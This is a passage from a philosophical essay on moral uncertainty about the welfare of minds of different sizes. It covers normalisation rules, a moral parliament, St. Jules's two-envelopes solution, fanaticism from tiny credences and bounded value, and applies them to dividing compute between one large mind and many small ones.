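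One possible rule gives each theory's best option a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0. In the example, the small minds would then score 0.9 and the large mind 0.1, so the more probable theory would determine the choice. Tomasik doubts that this rule works in general. If you were unsure whether only your own welfare matters or that of all animals, the rule would probably favour selfishness, because it is much easier to get close to the best outcome for yourself than for all animals. It also doesn't work for a theory with no best possible outcome.

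Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to its probability, and the factions bargain. With superlinear growth, dividing the compute is a poor bargain compared with a lottery for all of it. A 90 to 10 division would produce 900 small minds and one mind of size 100. On the quadratic theory, this is worth 10,900 small minds, compared with 1,000,000 for a single mind that uses the whole budget. A lottery with a 10 per cent chance of using the whole budget for the large mind, and otherwise for small minds, would have a much higher expected value than the division on the quadratic theory, at 100,900. On the constant theory, the lottery is almost as good as the division, at 900.1 small minds compared with 901.

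St. Jules, one of Fischer's co-authors on conscious subsystems, instead argues in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* that we should hold the value of human welfare fixed and let the value of other minds vary. We know directly how bad our own pain feels, and learning how many neurons we have doesn't change that. Theories of welfare have to explain this experience. This approach treats much of the uncertainty about other minds as factual. St. Jules allows that there may be several human reference points, such as pain and the frustration of considered desires. If we don't know how these compare, the two envelopes problem returns within human welfare, and St. Jules suggests that a parliament could handle it.

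In the example, fixing the value of a human mind favours the large mind if a human mind has size 1, and the small minds if it has size 1,000. With these probabilities, the result switches when a human mind has a size of about 10.5, so the large mind is the better choice only if it is more than about 95 times the size of a human mind.

A vast mind could follow the same advice, hold the value of its own welfare fixed, and conclude that the compute should go to human-sized minds. St. Jules accepts a similar result for humans and aliens, who could each give the other more weight than the other gives itself. The two sides have different evidence because each directly knows only its own experiences. But this would be an odd basis for designing minds, since the best choice would depend on who was making it.

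### Tiny credences in huge values

Measuring in human units also lets improbable theories dominate. Suppose small minds are human-sized, capacity is either constant or quadratic in size, and we maximise expected welfare. One mind of size 1,000 is then better than 1,000 small minds if quadratic growth has a probability of more than about one in a thousand. For a mind of size 1,000,000 compared with a million small minds, the threshold falls to about one in a million, so favouring a larger mind seems to require less evidence.

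Tomasik notes that under a steeper law, with moral weight growing exponentially with neuron count, someone with 0.00001 per cent more neurons than everyone else would matter more than all other humans combined. St. Jules points out that even a small probability of fast enough growth could give a single whale more expected moral weight than every living human. He calls this absurd and thinks it would be "far too fanatical" to set priorities on that basis.

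To reject these conclusions, we need a reason to stop following expected value at some point. One option is to ignore probabilities below a certain level, but any such level seems arbitrary. MacAskill instead suggests that there is a limit to how good a world can be, because there are only so many kinds of good experience. If the best possible world were 100 times as good as one with 1,000 happy small minds, a gamble that yields nothing when it fails would need at least a 1 per cent chance of success to be as good as having those small minds for certain.

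Capping the value a world can have prevents tiny probabilities from dominating, but weakens the case for vast minds if welfare grows superlinearly with a mind's size. As a world approaches the cap, further welfare adds almost nothing to its value, whether it comes from adding another million small minds or from making one vast mind a million times happier.
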